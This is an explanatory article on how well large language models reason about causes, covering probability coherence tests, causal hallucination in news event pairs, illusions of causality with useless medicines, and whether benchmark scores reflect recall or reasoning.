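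The thesis also reports an exception: when prompts used random names and irrelevant text, reasoning before answering raised the fitted background rates of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 by more than 0.8. It lowered the fitted strength of one cause by about 0.87 in both models, and that of the other by 0.62 in Opus 4 and 0.50 in Opus 4.1. Changes this large might come from a fault in how the software read the answers, but they are a reason not to assume that more reasoning always produces more orderly judgments.

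### What changed from the four-model study

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) had used the same stories a year earlier to test GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini-Pro, with more mixed results. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away, rating one cause as less likely when told that the other was present. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro rated it as more likely, and they violated independence more than the students did. The larger study added many newer models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, and most of these behaved like GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus.

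The formula changed too. The four-model study used a logistic formula, which adds up a weight for each cause and converts the total into a probability. It fitted the answers consistently better than noisy-OR, but Dettki switched to noisy-OR because its numbers are easier to interpret as strengths. Whether a set of answers is coherent depends on the formula. Noisy-OR requires the three answers about a dry lawn to be equal, but the logistic formula does not, so a model that gives three different answers has not necessarily contradicted itself.

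The two studies also differ on whether the models used outside knowledge. In the four-model study, the fitted strengths of the two causes differed by at least 0.45 for every model but only 0.12 for the average student (on the logistic scale, where strengths can exceed 1). The researchers took this as a sign that the models drew on knowledge of economics, weather and sociology. The larger study found no significant difference between the three stories for any model. But its test pooled the answers to all eleven questions and compared their overall spread between stories, so it could easily have missed a difference in the strength of one cause.

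GPT-4's results suggest that names affect some models' judgments. With real names, its fitted strengths were 0.13 for one cause and 0.90 for the other. With random strings, both were 0.81, and its R² on held-out questions rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

Dettki and colleagues also tested an explanation for why people and models treat separate causes as if they went together. The mutation sampler, a theory of human reasoning, proposes that people estimate a probability by imagining specific cases. They start from a case where everything is present or everything is absent, then change one variable at a time. If they stop early, most of the imagined cases still have both causes or neither, so the causes seem linked. Adding this process improved the fit for the students and for every model except GPT-4o. A better fit shows that a language model's errors resemble those this process would produce, but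 not that the model works this way inside.

Averaging probably explains some of the very high coherence scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's typical error was smaller on held-out questions (0.016) than on the answers used to fit its strengths (0.052). That would be odd unless the held-out test used averages across stories, which smooth out individual inconsistencies. Averaging may have raised the students' score of 0.94 even more. In the four-model study, separate fits for each student gave a correlation of about 0.77 between fitted and actual answers, or an R² of only about 0.6.

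### Causes that nobody mentioned

Strict rule-following works well for puzzles but can lead to poor medical diagnoses. Suppose a doctor tells a model that an infection and a drug reaction can each cause a rash, and that this patient has a rash but has not taken the drug. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fitted numbers give a 0.998 probability of infection. The students' numbers give 0.77, because the students allowed for other causes of a rash. If rashes often have other causes, a doctor who relied on Gemini's figure would stop looking for them too soon.

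Dettki and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts did not say whether to ignore unmentioned causes, so neither reading is wrong. The students may also have allowed for unmentioned causes less than it appears. They answered with a slider that started at 50, and reluctance to move it far would produce much the same answers as believing in weak causes and a high background rate. Their average answers spanned 66 points, compared with at least 78 for each model in the four-model study.

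A user can check whether a model allows for unlisted causes by asking how likely the effect is when none of the listed causes is present. An answer of 0 for a rash implies that only the causes the doctor mentioned can produce it.

### One link in two graphs

The Markov condition also applies to the study by Keshmirian and colleagues, in which people and models rated a link as stronger inside a chain than under a common cause. If A is interest rates, C loan defaults and B inflation, the chain is A → C → B and the common cause is A ← C → B. Once we know whether there were defaults, A tells us nothing more about inflation in either graph. The two graphs even fit the same data equally well, because

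P(A) × P(C | A) × P(B | C) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Both sides contain the same P(B | C), so switching graphs gives no reason to change the strength of the link from defaults to inflation.

Each participant saw only one kind of graph, so the inconsistency is between groups, and no participant directly contradicted themselves. The models favoured the chain by about three points, which is likewise a difference between separate prompts.

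A second effect made no reliable difference to people's ratings, which is evidence against the theory that a cause seems weaker when its influence is spread over several effects. Keshmirian and colleagues prefer the explanation that the middle of a chain looks like a mechanism, which predicts higher ratings for the whole chain. They also suggest that the earlier cause might seem to pass some of its strength along, which predicts a higher rating only for the last link. Ratings of the link from interest rates to defaults could help distinguish these two explanations.

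The resemblance between models and people at temperatures between 1.0 and 1.9 may come partly from randomness in the models' answers. The researchers measured the distance between the ratings for the two graphs without regard to which graph was rated higher, so random answers alone produce some distance. Two sets of 100 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 100 would be about 4 points apart on average, compared with a difference of 8.7 between people's average ratings for the two graphs. Raising the temperature would therefore have moved a model some way towards the human figure even if it had no preference for chains.

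### Sums that should come to zero

Some tests of coherence need no causal graph at all. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asks a model for several related probabilities in separate questions, then combines them in sums that should equal zero. For the lawn, one such sum is

P(wet and rain) + P(wet and no rain) − P(wet) = 0.446 + 0.230 − 0.676 = 0.

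The models' sums departed from zero in systematic ways, as people's do. This is informative because random errors would tend to cancel out over many questions. Suppose a model pulls every probability a fifth of the way towards 0.5. Its three answers become 0.457, 0.284 and 0.641, and the sum is 0.10 instead of zero. In a sum with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms, such as P(rain) + P(sprinkler) − P(both) − P(either), the distortions cancel and the result is still zero, so a tester who used only such sums would wrongly conclude that the model was coherent.

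But a pattern like people's is weak evidence that a model thinks like them. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* points out that answering 0.5 to every question would produce a similar pattern. Repeating each question helps to rule this out, because people's answers vary from one repetition to the next.

### If A causes B and B causes C

Other tests check whether a model follows a chain of statements to its conclusion. In *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a failure of transitivity in which the question-answering model Macaw answered yes to "Is a magpie a bird?" and "Does a bird have wings?" but no to "Does a magpie have wings?". They also cite a failure of negation, in which Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not one.

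Causal claims can't always be tested the same way, because causation is not always transitive. A falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker alive, but the boulder does not improve the hiker's chances of survival, because the danger it creates cancels out the benefit of ducking. *Teaching Transformers Causal Reasoning through Axiomatic Training* (2024), which uses transitivity to train small models, therefore adds an assumption of stability to the rule. This assumption excludes cases where one variable has no influence on another only because its effects cancel exactly. Formally, the paper's rule is that if X has no effect on Y, then for any third variable A, either A has no effect on Y or X has no effect on A.

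Even where the rule holds, yes-or-no questions can make a coherent model look inconsistent. Suppose heavy rain raises the chance of a flooded road by 0.6, and a flooded road raises the chance of a late delivery by 0.5. If rain affects deliveries only through the road, it raises the chance of a late delivery by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A model that answers "yes" only for effects above 0.4 would answer "yes" for both links and "no" for the whole chain without contradicting itself. Asking for numbers avoids this problem. If the model gave 0.6 and 0.5 for the links but 0.55 for the whole chain, its answers would be coherent only if they allowed for another route from rain to late deliveries.

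### Probabilities below zero

The test by González and Nori, which estimates probabilities of necessity and sufficiency from a model's plain and counterfactual answers, can expose incoherence in an unusually obvious way. In their example, the probability that divisibility by 3 is necessary for divisibility by 6 is

(multiples of 6 − numbers that would be multiples of 6 if none were divisible by 3) / multiples of 6.

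There are 66 multiples of 6 between 1 and 400, and none would remain if no number were divisible by 3, so the answer is 66/66, or 1. If a model gets 5% of the counterfactual questions wrong and says that 20 of the 400 numbers would still be divisible by 6, the estimate drops to 46/66, or 0.70. If it gets 20% wrong, the estimate is (66 − 80)/66, or −0.21, which is impossible for a probability. González and Nori got similar results when they added random errors to the true answers. With 5% errors the estimates ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9, and with 20% they were negative.

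Several estimates from real models were also negative. If the cause never prevents the effect, as the formula assumes, a tester can see that something is wrong with these estimates without knowing the right answer. GPT-4's estimates matched the truth only for the puzzle about divisibility by 6, not for the puzzles about even sums and sharing candies. GPT-2, a much weaker model, got the probability of necessity right for even sums but not the probability of sufficiency, so one correct estimate can easily be luck.

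A model's overall probability can also be correct because its mistakes cancel out, as when it wrongly says that a condition was unnecessary in one case and wrongly says that it was necessary in another. To catch such mistakes, *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024) checks necessity and sufficiency case by case and reports how often the model is wrong. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) applied these error rates to 50 school mathematics problems. OpenAI's o1 did best, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the small Llama models did worst, so GPT-4's success on divisibility by 6 did not extend to other fairly simple arithmetic. Unlike the fits to the lawn questions, these error rates require known answers, so they measure accuracy as well as coherence.

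### Coherent answers from false strengths

A model's probability judgments can pass every test of coherence and still be wrong. Suppose they are based on a herbal remedy curing headaches with a strength of 0.8, when the remedy does nothing. The probabilities for the remedy will be the same as those we calculated for the sprinkler, and fully coherent. But the chance of recovery with the remedy alone will be given as 0.82, when the true figure is the background rate of 0.10.

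The collider experiments contain a real example of this. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about one world where high urbanization raises social mobility and another where high urbanization lowers it. These claims cannot both be true of the same society, yet a single set of causal strengths fitted its answers about both worlds almost perfectly. When random strings replaced the variable names, the fitted strength was 0.996, although nobody can know how strongly one meaningless string causes another. The model had inferred near-certainty from the word "causes" and then reasoned consistently from that assumption.

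## How often do models see a cause where there is none?

When a prompt states that one thing causes another, there is little reason to doubt the link, but most texts are less explicit. A news report may mention thirty events and leave the reader to work out which caused which. Gao and colleagues tested how well four OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 could do this, and found that the models tended to report a causal link whether or not there was one. They called this causal hallucination, which differs from overstating the strength of a real link, as models sometimes did in CRAB.

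### Pairs of events in a sentence

In event causality identification, a model reads a text in which two events are marked and says whether one caused the other. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, a factory suspends a worker, who returns minutes later with a gun, kills two women and injures a third. The question is whether there is a causal relationship between "suspended" and "injuring", and the reference answer is yes. Each question covers one pair of events, and most pairs in the standard datasets have no causal link.

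The best-known dataset is EventStoryLine, a collection of news articles in which annotators marked the causal pairs. On a sample of 1,000 pairs, GPT-4 was right about 94.7% of the causal pairs but only 41.4% of the non-causal ones. The published percentages imply roughly these counts:

| | Causal pairs | Non-causal pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answered yes | 178 | 476 |
| GPT-4 answered no | 10 | 336 |
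| Total | 188 | 812 |

GPT-4 found nearly all the real causes, but only 178 of the 654 causes it reported were real, a precision of 27%. Answering yes to every pair would have given a precision of 19%.

On Causal-TimeBank, another set of news articles, GPT-4's precision was only 6.1%. It called 61% of the non-causal pairs causal, about the same as on EventStoryLine (59%), but only about 4% of the pairs in Causal-TimeBank were causal, so the false links far outnumbered the real ones. The same can happen when a model checks every pair of variables to draw a causal graph, because most pairs have no direct link.

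Zeng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Event Causality Identification via Multi-source Evidence Fuzzy Aggregation*, tested some later models on samples from the same two datasets. The table gives their results for basic prompts, with GPT-4's earlier results for comparison.

| Model | EventStoryLine: precision | EventStoryLine: recall | Causal-TimeBank: precision | Causal-TimeBank: recall |
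|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27.2% | 94.7% | 6.1% | 97.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.1% | 64.7% | 15.4% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.6% | 62.3% | 20.5% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7% | 90.0% | 28.2% | 76.0% |

Zeng and colleagues tested the later models more strictly, asking about each pair in both orders and counting a link only if the two answers agreed on the direction. Even so, most of the links the models reported were false. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest precision of the four on EventStoryLine, although it reasons at length before answering.

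Zeng and colleagues improved precision by splitting the question up. Their method asks separately whether the first event came before the second, whether it was necessary for the second and whether it was enough to produce it, then combines the answers with three minor checks. With DeepSeek-R1, precision rose to 37.5% on EventStoryLine and 48.8% on Causal-TimeBank, but recall fell to 75.5% and 42.5%, meaning that the model missed more real causes.

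### What the causal hallucination rate measures

Zhao and Yan (2026), in *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination*, proposed a single number for the problem, the causal hallucination rate:

CHR = accuracy on causal pairs − accuracy on non-causal pairs.

GPT-4's CHR on EventStoryLine is 94.7 − 41.4 = 53.3. CHR is positive when a model leans towards "yes" and negative when it leans towards "no".

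Despite its name, CHR is not the share of reported links that are false. Let *h* be the share of causal pairs that a model calls causal, and *f* the share of non-causal pairs that it calls causal. Then

CHR = *h* − (1 − *f*) = *h* + *f* − 1,

mean accuracy = (*h* + 1 − *f*) / 2.

CHR depends on the sum of *h* and *f*, so it measures how readily the model answers yes, whereas mean accuracy depends on their difference and measures how well the model distinguishes the two kinds of pair. A model that guesses at random, with *h* = *f* = 0.5, has a CHR of 0, the same as a perfect model, but its mean accuracy is only 50%. CHR also worsens from 0 to 30 points if *h* improves from 0.6 to 0.9 while *f* stays at 0.4, even though the model reports no more false links than before.

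A model's accuracy on causal pairs is its mean accuracy plus half its CHR, and its accuracy on non-causal pairs is the mean minus half its CHR. These formulas don't work for every row of Zhao and Yan's results. They list GPT-4 with a CHR of 53.3 and a mean accuracy of 51.4, which would imply 78% on causal pairs and 25% on non-causal ones, but Gao and colleagues measured different rates. The 51.4 is GPT-4's accuracy over all pairs together, which is low because most pairs are non-causal. The true mean of the two rates is about 68. The row for MRBalance, a method in which several models debate the answer, implies an impossible 100.3% on causal pairs, so it may have the same fault.

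### Training small models on written reasoning

Zhao and Yan wanted to reduce causal hallucination in models small enough to run cheaply. Their main example was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that originally answered yes to almost every question. They trained it on reasoning traces, which are worked explanations that end in an answer.

A large Qwen model first wrote two sample explanations, one for a causal pair and one for a non-causal pair. Llama 3.1 8B used them as a guide to write explanations for thousands of pairs from EventStoryLine, and the researchers kept only those that reached the right answer. Llama then rewrote each remaining explanation in its own words before training on it. If the rewritten version reached a wrong answer, the researchers used the original.

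The results below are for news topics that the small models were not trained on. The two accuracies are calculated from CHR and the mean, and Qwen's figures for non-causal pairs match those in an appendix. GPT-4's figures come from Gao and colleagues' sample, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

| Model | Causal pairs right | Non-causal pairs right | CHR | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
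| Qwen2.5-1.5B, original | 94.7% | 11.2% | 83.5 | 53.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained | 69.1% | 62.9% | 6.3 | 66.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, original | 93.8% | 17.4% | 76.4 | 55.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained without rewriting | 64.1% | 46.9% | 17.1 | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained | 68.0% | 58.9% | 9.1 | 63.4% |
| GPT-4 | 94.7% | 41.4% | 53.3 | 68.1% |

The fourth row shows why CHR should be read alongside accuracy. When Llama 3.2 1B was trained on explanations it had not rewritten, its CHR fell by 59 points but its mean accuracy stayed the same. The model had learned to answer yes less often but was no better at recognising causes. Similarly, the trained Qwen model has a far lower CHR than GPT-4 but also a slightly lower mean accuracy.

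The full method improved Qwen's judgment, but most of the pairs it labeled causal would still be non-causal. One test set has 630 causal pairs and 3,478 non-causal ones. At the rates in the table, the original model would label about 3,690 pairs causal and be right about 16% of them, barely above the 15% it would get by labeling every pair causal. The trained model would label about 1,730 pairs causal and be right about 25% of them, but it would also miss about 195 causal pairs, up from 33.

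Longer explanations seemed to help. In a separate comparison, CHR was 59.8 after training on explanations that averaged 242 tokens, 34.7 with 317 tokens and 30.6 with 482. But Qwen wrote the shortest set and Llama the other two, so length was not the only difference. Discarding wrong explanations may also have made the training too easy. One training set kept 85% of the available causal pairs but only 43% of the non-causal ones. The missing pairs probably include many where Llama 3.1 8B wrongly identified a cause, and these are the most useful examples for training a small model.

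The improvement carried over to other texts. These are Qwen's results after training only on sentences from EventStoryLine:

| Test | CHR before | CHR after | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-TimeBank (news) | 84.6 | 11.4 | 51.5% | 66.8% |
| MAVEN-ERE (Wikipedia) | 84.7 | 11.1 | 52.5% | 64.9% |
| EventStoryLine, events in different sentences | 54.5 | 1.4 | 59.8% | 69.9% |

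Real causes are so rare in Causal-TimeBank that these gains would raise precision there only from about 4% to 7%.

Zhao and Yan also tried to mislead the trained model by putting the wrong answer in the prompt as "provided information". Its mean accuracy fell only from 66.0% to 63.1%. They don't report how the same hint affected the original model, so it isn't clear how much of this resistance came from the training.

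### Longer texts and crowded texts

Models do not always lean towards "yes". In *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole EventStoryLine documents, with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs. They first varied the length of the text while keeping the number of events between 20 and 40, then varied the number of events while keeping the length between 600 and 1,000 words. The table gives accuracy on causal pairs minus accuracy on non-causal pairs, the same calculation as CHR.

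| Model | Under 300 words | 300–600 words | 600–1,000 words | Under 20 events | 20–40 events | 40–60 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +4.2 | +20.3 | +46.8 | +40.6 | +25.7 | +17.8 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −41.5 | −5.7 | +8.7 | +3.3 | +12.3 | −30.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.0 | +8.0 | +29.3 | +19.3 | +15.1 | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −49.3 | −23.2 | −12.3 | −1.0 | −16.0 | −60.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | +35.6 | +41.8 | +44.7 | +41.4 | +34.0 | +27.9 |

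In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every model leaned further towards "yes" as the texts got longer, and was less inclined to say "yes" with 40 to 60 events than with under 20. The paper emphasises how differently the models behaved, but both of these shared patterns could come from how densely events are packed into the text, because a longer text spreads the same events over more words and adding events without adding length packs them closer together. Gao and colleagues found something similar in single sentences, where most of the models they tested answered "no" more often as the number of events grew.

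The last two rows suggest that whether a model reports too many or too few causes depends largely on training, since the two models share a design and differ in their later training. Qwen2.5-14B was prone to causal neglect, but after training on the output of DeepSeek-R1, which scored +29.5 on the shortest texts, it reported too many causes.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning shifted the lean unpredictably. On the shortest texts, it moved GPT-3.5 Turbo away from causal answers, from +4.2 to −46.5. In Gao and colleagues' tests, worked examples of such reasoning moved an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, toward causal answers. Its accuracy rose from 74.4% to 97.1% on causal pairs and fell from 67.7% to 41.1% on non-causal pairs.

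As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues ask models whether the earlier event led to the later one and whether the later event would still have happened without it. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-14B, which have opposite biases, each answer both questions five times. The method reports a cause only if the share of yes answers is higher for the first question than for the second. Its accuracy averaged 72.5% across the three text lengths, compared with 69.1% for a simple vote by the same two models on whether there was a causal link. Comparing the two answers seems to matter, because when Gao and colleagues used a single counterfactual question, text-davinci-003 called more than 99% of the non-causal pairs causal.

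### Medicines that do nothing

Annotators can be wrong about which causal links in a news story are real. In a trial with invented patients, the recovery rates show whether the data support a causal link. Psychologists use such trials in the contingency judgment task, in which people learn whether each of a series of patients took a medicine and whether each recovered, then rate how well the medicine works from 0 to 100. If the recovery rate is the same with and without the medicine, the data give no evidence that it works. People often rate it above 0 anyway, an error known as the illusion of causality.

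The 2024 version of *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* gave three models 1,000 series of this kind, each with 20 to 100 patients. The treatments ranged from invented drugs and "medicine A" to acupuncture and paracetamol. The models had to reply with only a number, where 0 meant "non-effective", 50 meant "quite effective" and 100 meant "totally effective".

| Model | Average rating | Median rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
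|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.2 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.5 | 50 | 12.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.8 | 50 | 28.5% |

The 2025 version repeated every series ten times and got similar averages. The models gave invented treatments slightly higher scores than familiar ones, so they were not simply recalling that familiar treatments such as paracetamol work.

Both versions treat any rating above 0 as an illusion, which is too strict. In the one series that the 2025 version prints in full, 13 of the 26 patients who took the medicine recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not. (The paper's summary table gives 80% for both groups, but the list works out at 50%.) The causal power is 0 / 0.5 = 0, which is the best single guess. But the medicine might have a modest effect that a group of only six untreated patients can't reveal. Suppose an ideal reasoner starts by treating every background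 rate and every strength from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After seeing these 32 patients, its average estimate of the medicine's strength would be about 22 out of 100. Because the scale stops at 0, uncertainty can only push the average up. A longer series would bring it closer to 0.

Gemini's average of 34 is therefore less unreasonable than it looks, but GPT-4o-mini's 75 is hard to defend on any reading of the data. Claude and Gemini may have had medians of 50 because they reported the recovery rate among patients who took the medicine, as the models in Wong's headache problems tended to do. That rate is 50% in the printed series, though this explanation only works if most of the series had similar rates. The models were also told to reply with only a number, so they couldn't write out a tally of up to 100 patients. The results are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do if it could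 count first.

In a test closer to everyday use, the 2024 version had the models act as journalists and write headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about absurd correlations, such as one between air quality in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. GPT-4o-mini wrote a causal headline for 35.4% of the abstracts, Gemini for 28.9% and Claude for 17.5%. An earlier study found exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. The comparison is loose, because the press releases covered real research, and a headline like "How Clean Air in Hilo is Driving Your Craving for Avocado Toast" may be a joke. Still, GPT-4o-mini wrote causal headlines slightly more often for abstracts warning that correlation does not imply causation than for abstracts that used causal language.

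A third test, on superstitions, is harder to interpret. The models read, for example, that breaking a mirror is said to bring seven years of bad luck, followed by two personal stories that undercut the belief. In one, the bad luck began before the mirror broke. The models then rated how likely the outcome was, given the cause. The average ratings were 57.0 for GPT-4o-mini, 27.3 for Claude and 13.7 for Gemini. But the rating is for the probability of bad luck after breaking a mirror, and people who never break one have bad luck too. A model could therefore give a rating well above 0 without attributing the bad luck to the mirror.

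### Where the false causes may come from

Gao and colleagues suspect that models infer false causes because of the human writing they are trained on. People write that frost killed the tomatoes, but hardly anyone writes that frost did not cause a traffic jam. The training text therefore contains many examples of causes and very few of events explicitly described as unrelated.

Gao and colleagues also suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer, makes models more likely to see causes where there are none. To test this, they applied the method to a small Google model, Flan-T5-Large, using a public set of preferences collected by Anthropic. The model's accuracy on non-causal EventStoryLine pairs fell from 18.6% to 1.5%. The preferred answers in Anthropic's set contain "yes" about twice as often as "no", which might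 explain the drop. Results from OpenAI's models give less support to the idea. According to Gao and colleagues, text-davinci-003 is text-davinci-002 with this kind of training added. It was more accurate than text-davinci-002 on the non-causal pairs (67.7% against 43.1%), but less accurate on everyday cause-and-effect questions.

Models may also infer causes from the order of events. Joshi and colleagues found that their small Llama 2 model learned to treat whichever event the text named first as the cause, as did versions with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They then removed this cue by naming the events in both orders, so that only the timing remained. After training on statements such as "event1 preceded event2", the models tended to infer that the earlier event caused the later one, an error known as the post hoc fallacy. All three sizes of model made this inference more often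 than the 33.3% expected from guessing, and the larger ones made it more often than the smaller ones.

Guessing is a low baseline here. The models couldn't answer that the evidence was insufficient. The timing rules out "Y causes X", since an effect can't come before its cause. A careful reasoner who had to pick between "X causes Y" and no link might choose the causal answer half the time.

A counterfactual statement such as "If X had not happened, Y would not have happened" is much stronger evidence of a cause than the order of two events. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model, which inferred causes from the order of events, mostly failed to infer them from counterfactuals. After training on counterfactual statements, it chose "X causes Y" only 28.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

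Joshi and colleagues made the model more cautious by adding explicit statements to its training data that some events did, or did not, cause others. For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no link" more often than "X causes Y". But all the pairs in this test were causal in the hidden graph that the researchers had used to write the text. The training therefore corrected an unsupported inference but made more of the answers false, so it would look like a failure if judged only by accuracy.

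When models write out their reasoning, they sometimes invent a fact to link two events. Gao and colleagues read 100 wrong explanations from each of three models and found invented conditions in 45% of GPT-4's, compared with 31% of text-davinci-003's. In one news sentence, a man walked into his former office with a shotgun, shot three people and fled. Asked about "walked" and "fleeing", a model's explanation was that people flee from intimidating situations, that walking into the office was one, and that it therefore caused him to flee.

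### Could the models be right?

The explanation about the shotgun is absurd, but the answer is defensible. If the man had not walked into the office, he would not have shot anyone there or fled from it. By that standard, "walked" is a cause of "fleeing", just as "suspended" is a cause of "injuring" in the sentence about the factory. The annotators marked only the factory link as causal. If they left many real causal links unmarked, some of the causes counted as false in these studies are real.

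This objection is strongest for Causal-TimeBank, which mainly covers causes that the text states explicitly, as Zeng and colleagues note. Correctly inferring an unstated cause often counts as an error, so GPT-4's true precision is probably higher than the measured 6.1%.

In a sample of 1,000 pairs from EventStoryLine, GPT-4 reported 654 causes, 476 of which the annotators had not marked. If 90% of the 654 were real, the annotators would have missed about 411 causes, more than twice the 188 they marked. That is unlikely if "cause" means a main reason, but less so if it means anything without which the later event would not have happened.

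The questions rarely say which meaning of "cause" applies, and the answers depend on it. When Gao and colleagues asked text-davinci-003 about a "one-step" causal relationship, its accuracy on non-causal pairs rose from 67.7% to 91.7%, but its accuracy on causal pairs fell from 74.4% to 44.4%.

Missing labels can't explain all of the errors, though. Qwen2.5-14B and the version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output erred in opposite directions on the same pairs, so no correction to the labels would make both right. The original Qwen2.5-1.5B classified 88.8% of non-causal pairs and 94.7% of causal pairs as causal, so it hardly distinguished between them. Missing labels also can't explain GPT-4o-mini's ratings of useless medicines, which didn't depend on annotators.

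To find out how many of the causal links counted as a model's errors are real, researchers could give new judges a written definition of a cause and ask them to label pairs that the original annotators marked non-causal. The judges should see both pairs the model called causal and pairs it called non-causal, without knowing which are which. If they found causes equally often in both groups, the model's extra links would be no more likely to be real than pairs picked at random from those the annotators marked non-causal.

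## Do benchmark scores show causal reasoning or recall?

GPT-4, which reported hundreds of false causes in news articles, did very well on another kind of causal question. In *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI models the names of two variables and asked which one causes the other. They used the Tübingen pairs, a set of more than a hundred known causal relationships from fields such as physics, biology and soil science. The best result was 97% accuracy. Statistical methods, which infer the direction from measurements of the two variables, had reached at most 83%.

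The models received only the names of the variables, not the measurements, so they may have recalled what people have written about those variables. A model capable only of recall would still be useful for listing known causes, but it couldn't help much with a new drug or an unfamiliar fault in a factory.

### Facts that somebody has already written down

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that language models answer causal questions only by recall. In their example, a scientist can discover that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places, but anyone can also read it on Wikipedia. Observations can't settle a causal question without causal assumptions, but a model can still pick up causal claims from text because many sentences state them outright. It learns which claims are common in the same way that it learns any other pattern of words.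 Some of those claims are false, which would explain why models are sometimes right about causes and sometimes wrong.

Kıcıman and colleagues had checked for a narrower kind of memory, whether the models had memorized the benchmarks themselves. When shown part of the Tübingen table, GPT-4 could fill in 61% of the rest, so the table was almost certainly in its training data. However, the models did about as well on sets of variables published after their training data ended. GPT-4 also correctly answered 92% of a set of what-if questions about basic physics, logic and common sense, 20 percentage points more than any earlier method. It identified necessary and sufficient causes in short stories with 86% accuracy, and some of those stories were new.

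These results show that the models weren't just repeating the test's answers. They are much weaker evidence against Zečević and colleagues' argument, because a new test can include questions about facts that have long been known, such as whether smoking causes lung cancer.

The parrot argument doesn't fully support Zečević and colleagues' claim that language models "cannot be causal". By their own definition, a model is causal for a given question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever the knowledge came from. People also learn most of what they know about lung cancer by reading. It is still unclear whether a model can work out an answer that nobody has written down.

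In a conversation that Kıcıman and colleagues print, GPT-4 was told that a toy shop's sales rose in December after it ran a new advertisement. GPT-4 pointed out that the holidays might explain the rise and recommended showing the old and new advertisements to two groups of customers. The owner then ran the old advertisement in a newspaper and sold $4,500 of toys, and ran the new one online and sold $6,000. GPT-4 recommended the new advertisement, although the two audiences might have differed in size and in how much they liked toys. Both answers needed the idea that something other than the advertisement could explain the difference in sales, but GPT-4 applied it only in the first. Many texts mention that toys sell well in December, and far fewer discuss a comparison spoiled in this way. That fits the recall explanation, though one conversation can't establish it.

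### Counting causal statements in the training text

The companies behind GPT-4 and similar models don't publish their training data. Feng, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models*, therefore used OLMo and BLOOM, two open models whose training text anyone can search. OLMo's training text contains "smoking causes lung cancer" 13,652 times and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across several sets of causal questions, the models were usually more accurate on relations that appeared more often in their training text. They were also less confident about a true relation when the reverse statement was relatively common.

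This is only a correlation, and relations that people write about often are also likely to be well established and easy to understand, either of which could make the questions easier. To separate these explanations, Feng and colleagues invented 100 relations between meaningless words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke". They inserted statements of each relation into ordinary documents up to 1,000 times and trained OLMo on the result. Average accuracy rose almost linearly with the number of insertions (a correlation of 0.97). Because the words were invented, OLMo could only have learned the relations from the inserted statements, so repetition itself improves a model's answers.

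The experiment shows that recall works, at least in a model with 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't rule out other methods. Feng and colleagues also found that models changed their estimates when the context changed, broadly as people did. Rain is likely to cause flooding in a city with poor drainage during a monsoon, but not in a well-drained city during a drizzle. A model that only recalled "rain causes flooding" would give the same estimate for both.

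### Problems that supply their own facts

Knowing what causes what in the world is a different ability from solving a causal problem that states all the relevant facts. An epidemiologist needs both, but a test can measure the problem-solving separately by using invented facts.

CLadder, released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023, does this with a program that chooses a causal graph and a set of probabilities, turns them into a short text, and calculates the answer to a yes-or-no question. Here is a made-up problem of the same kind. Severity of illness affects both whether patients get a treatment and whether they recover, and the treatment also affects recovery. Half of the patients are severely ill. Doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Among mild cases, 80% recover without treatment and 90% with it. Among severe cases, 30% recover without treatment and 40%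 with it. Would treating everyone increase the chance of recovery?

A simple comparison gives the wrong answer. Only 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated ones, because doctors mostly treat the sickest. The calculation has to hold the mix of patients fixed:

P(recovery if everyone is treated) = (0.5 × 0.90) + (0.5 × 0.40) = 0.65,

P(recovery if nobody is treated) = (0.5 × 0.80) + (0.5 × 0.30) = 0.55.

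The correct answer to the question about treatment is "yes", but a model could also reach it by recalling that treatments generally help patients. CLadder therefore includes versions with nonsense words and versions whose causal links contradict common sense.

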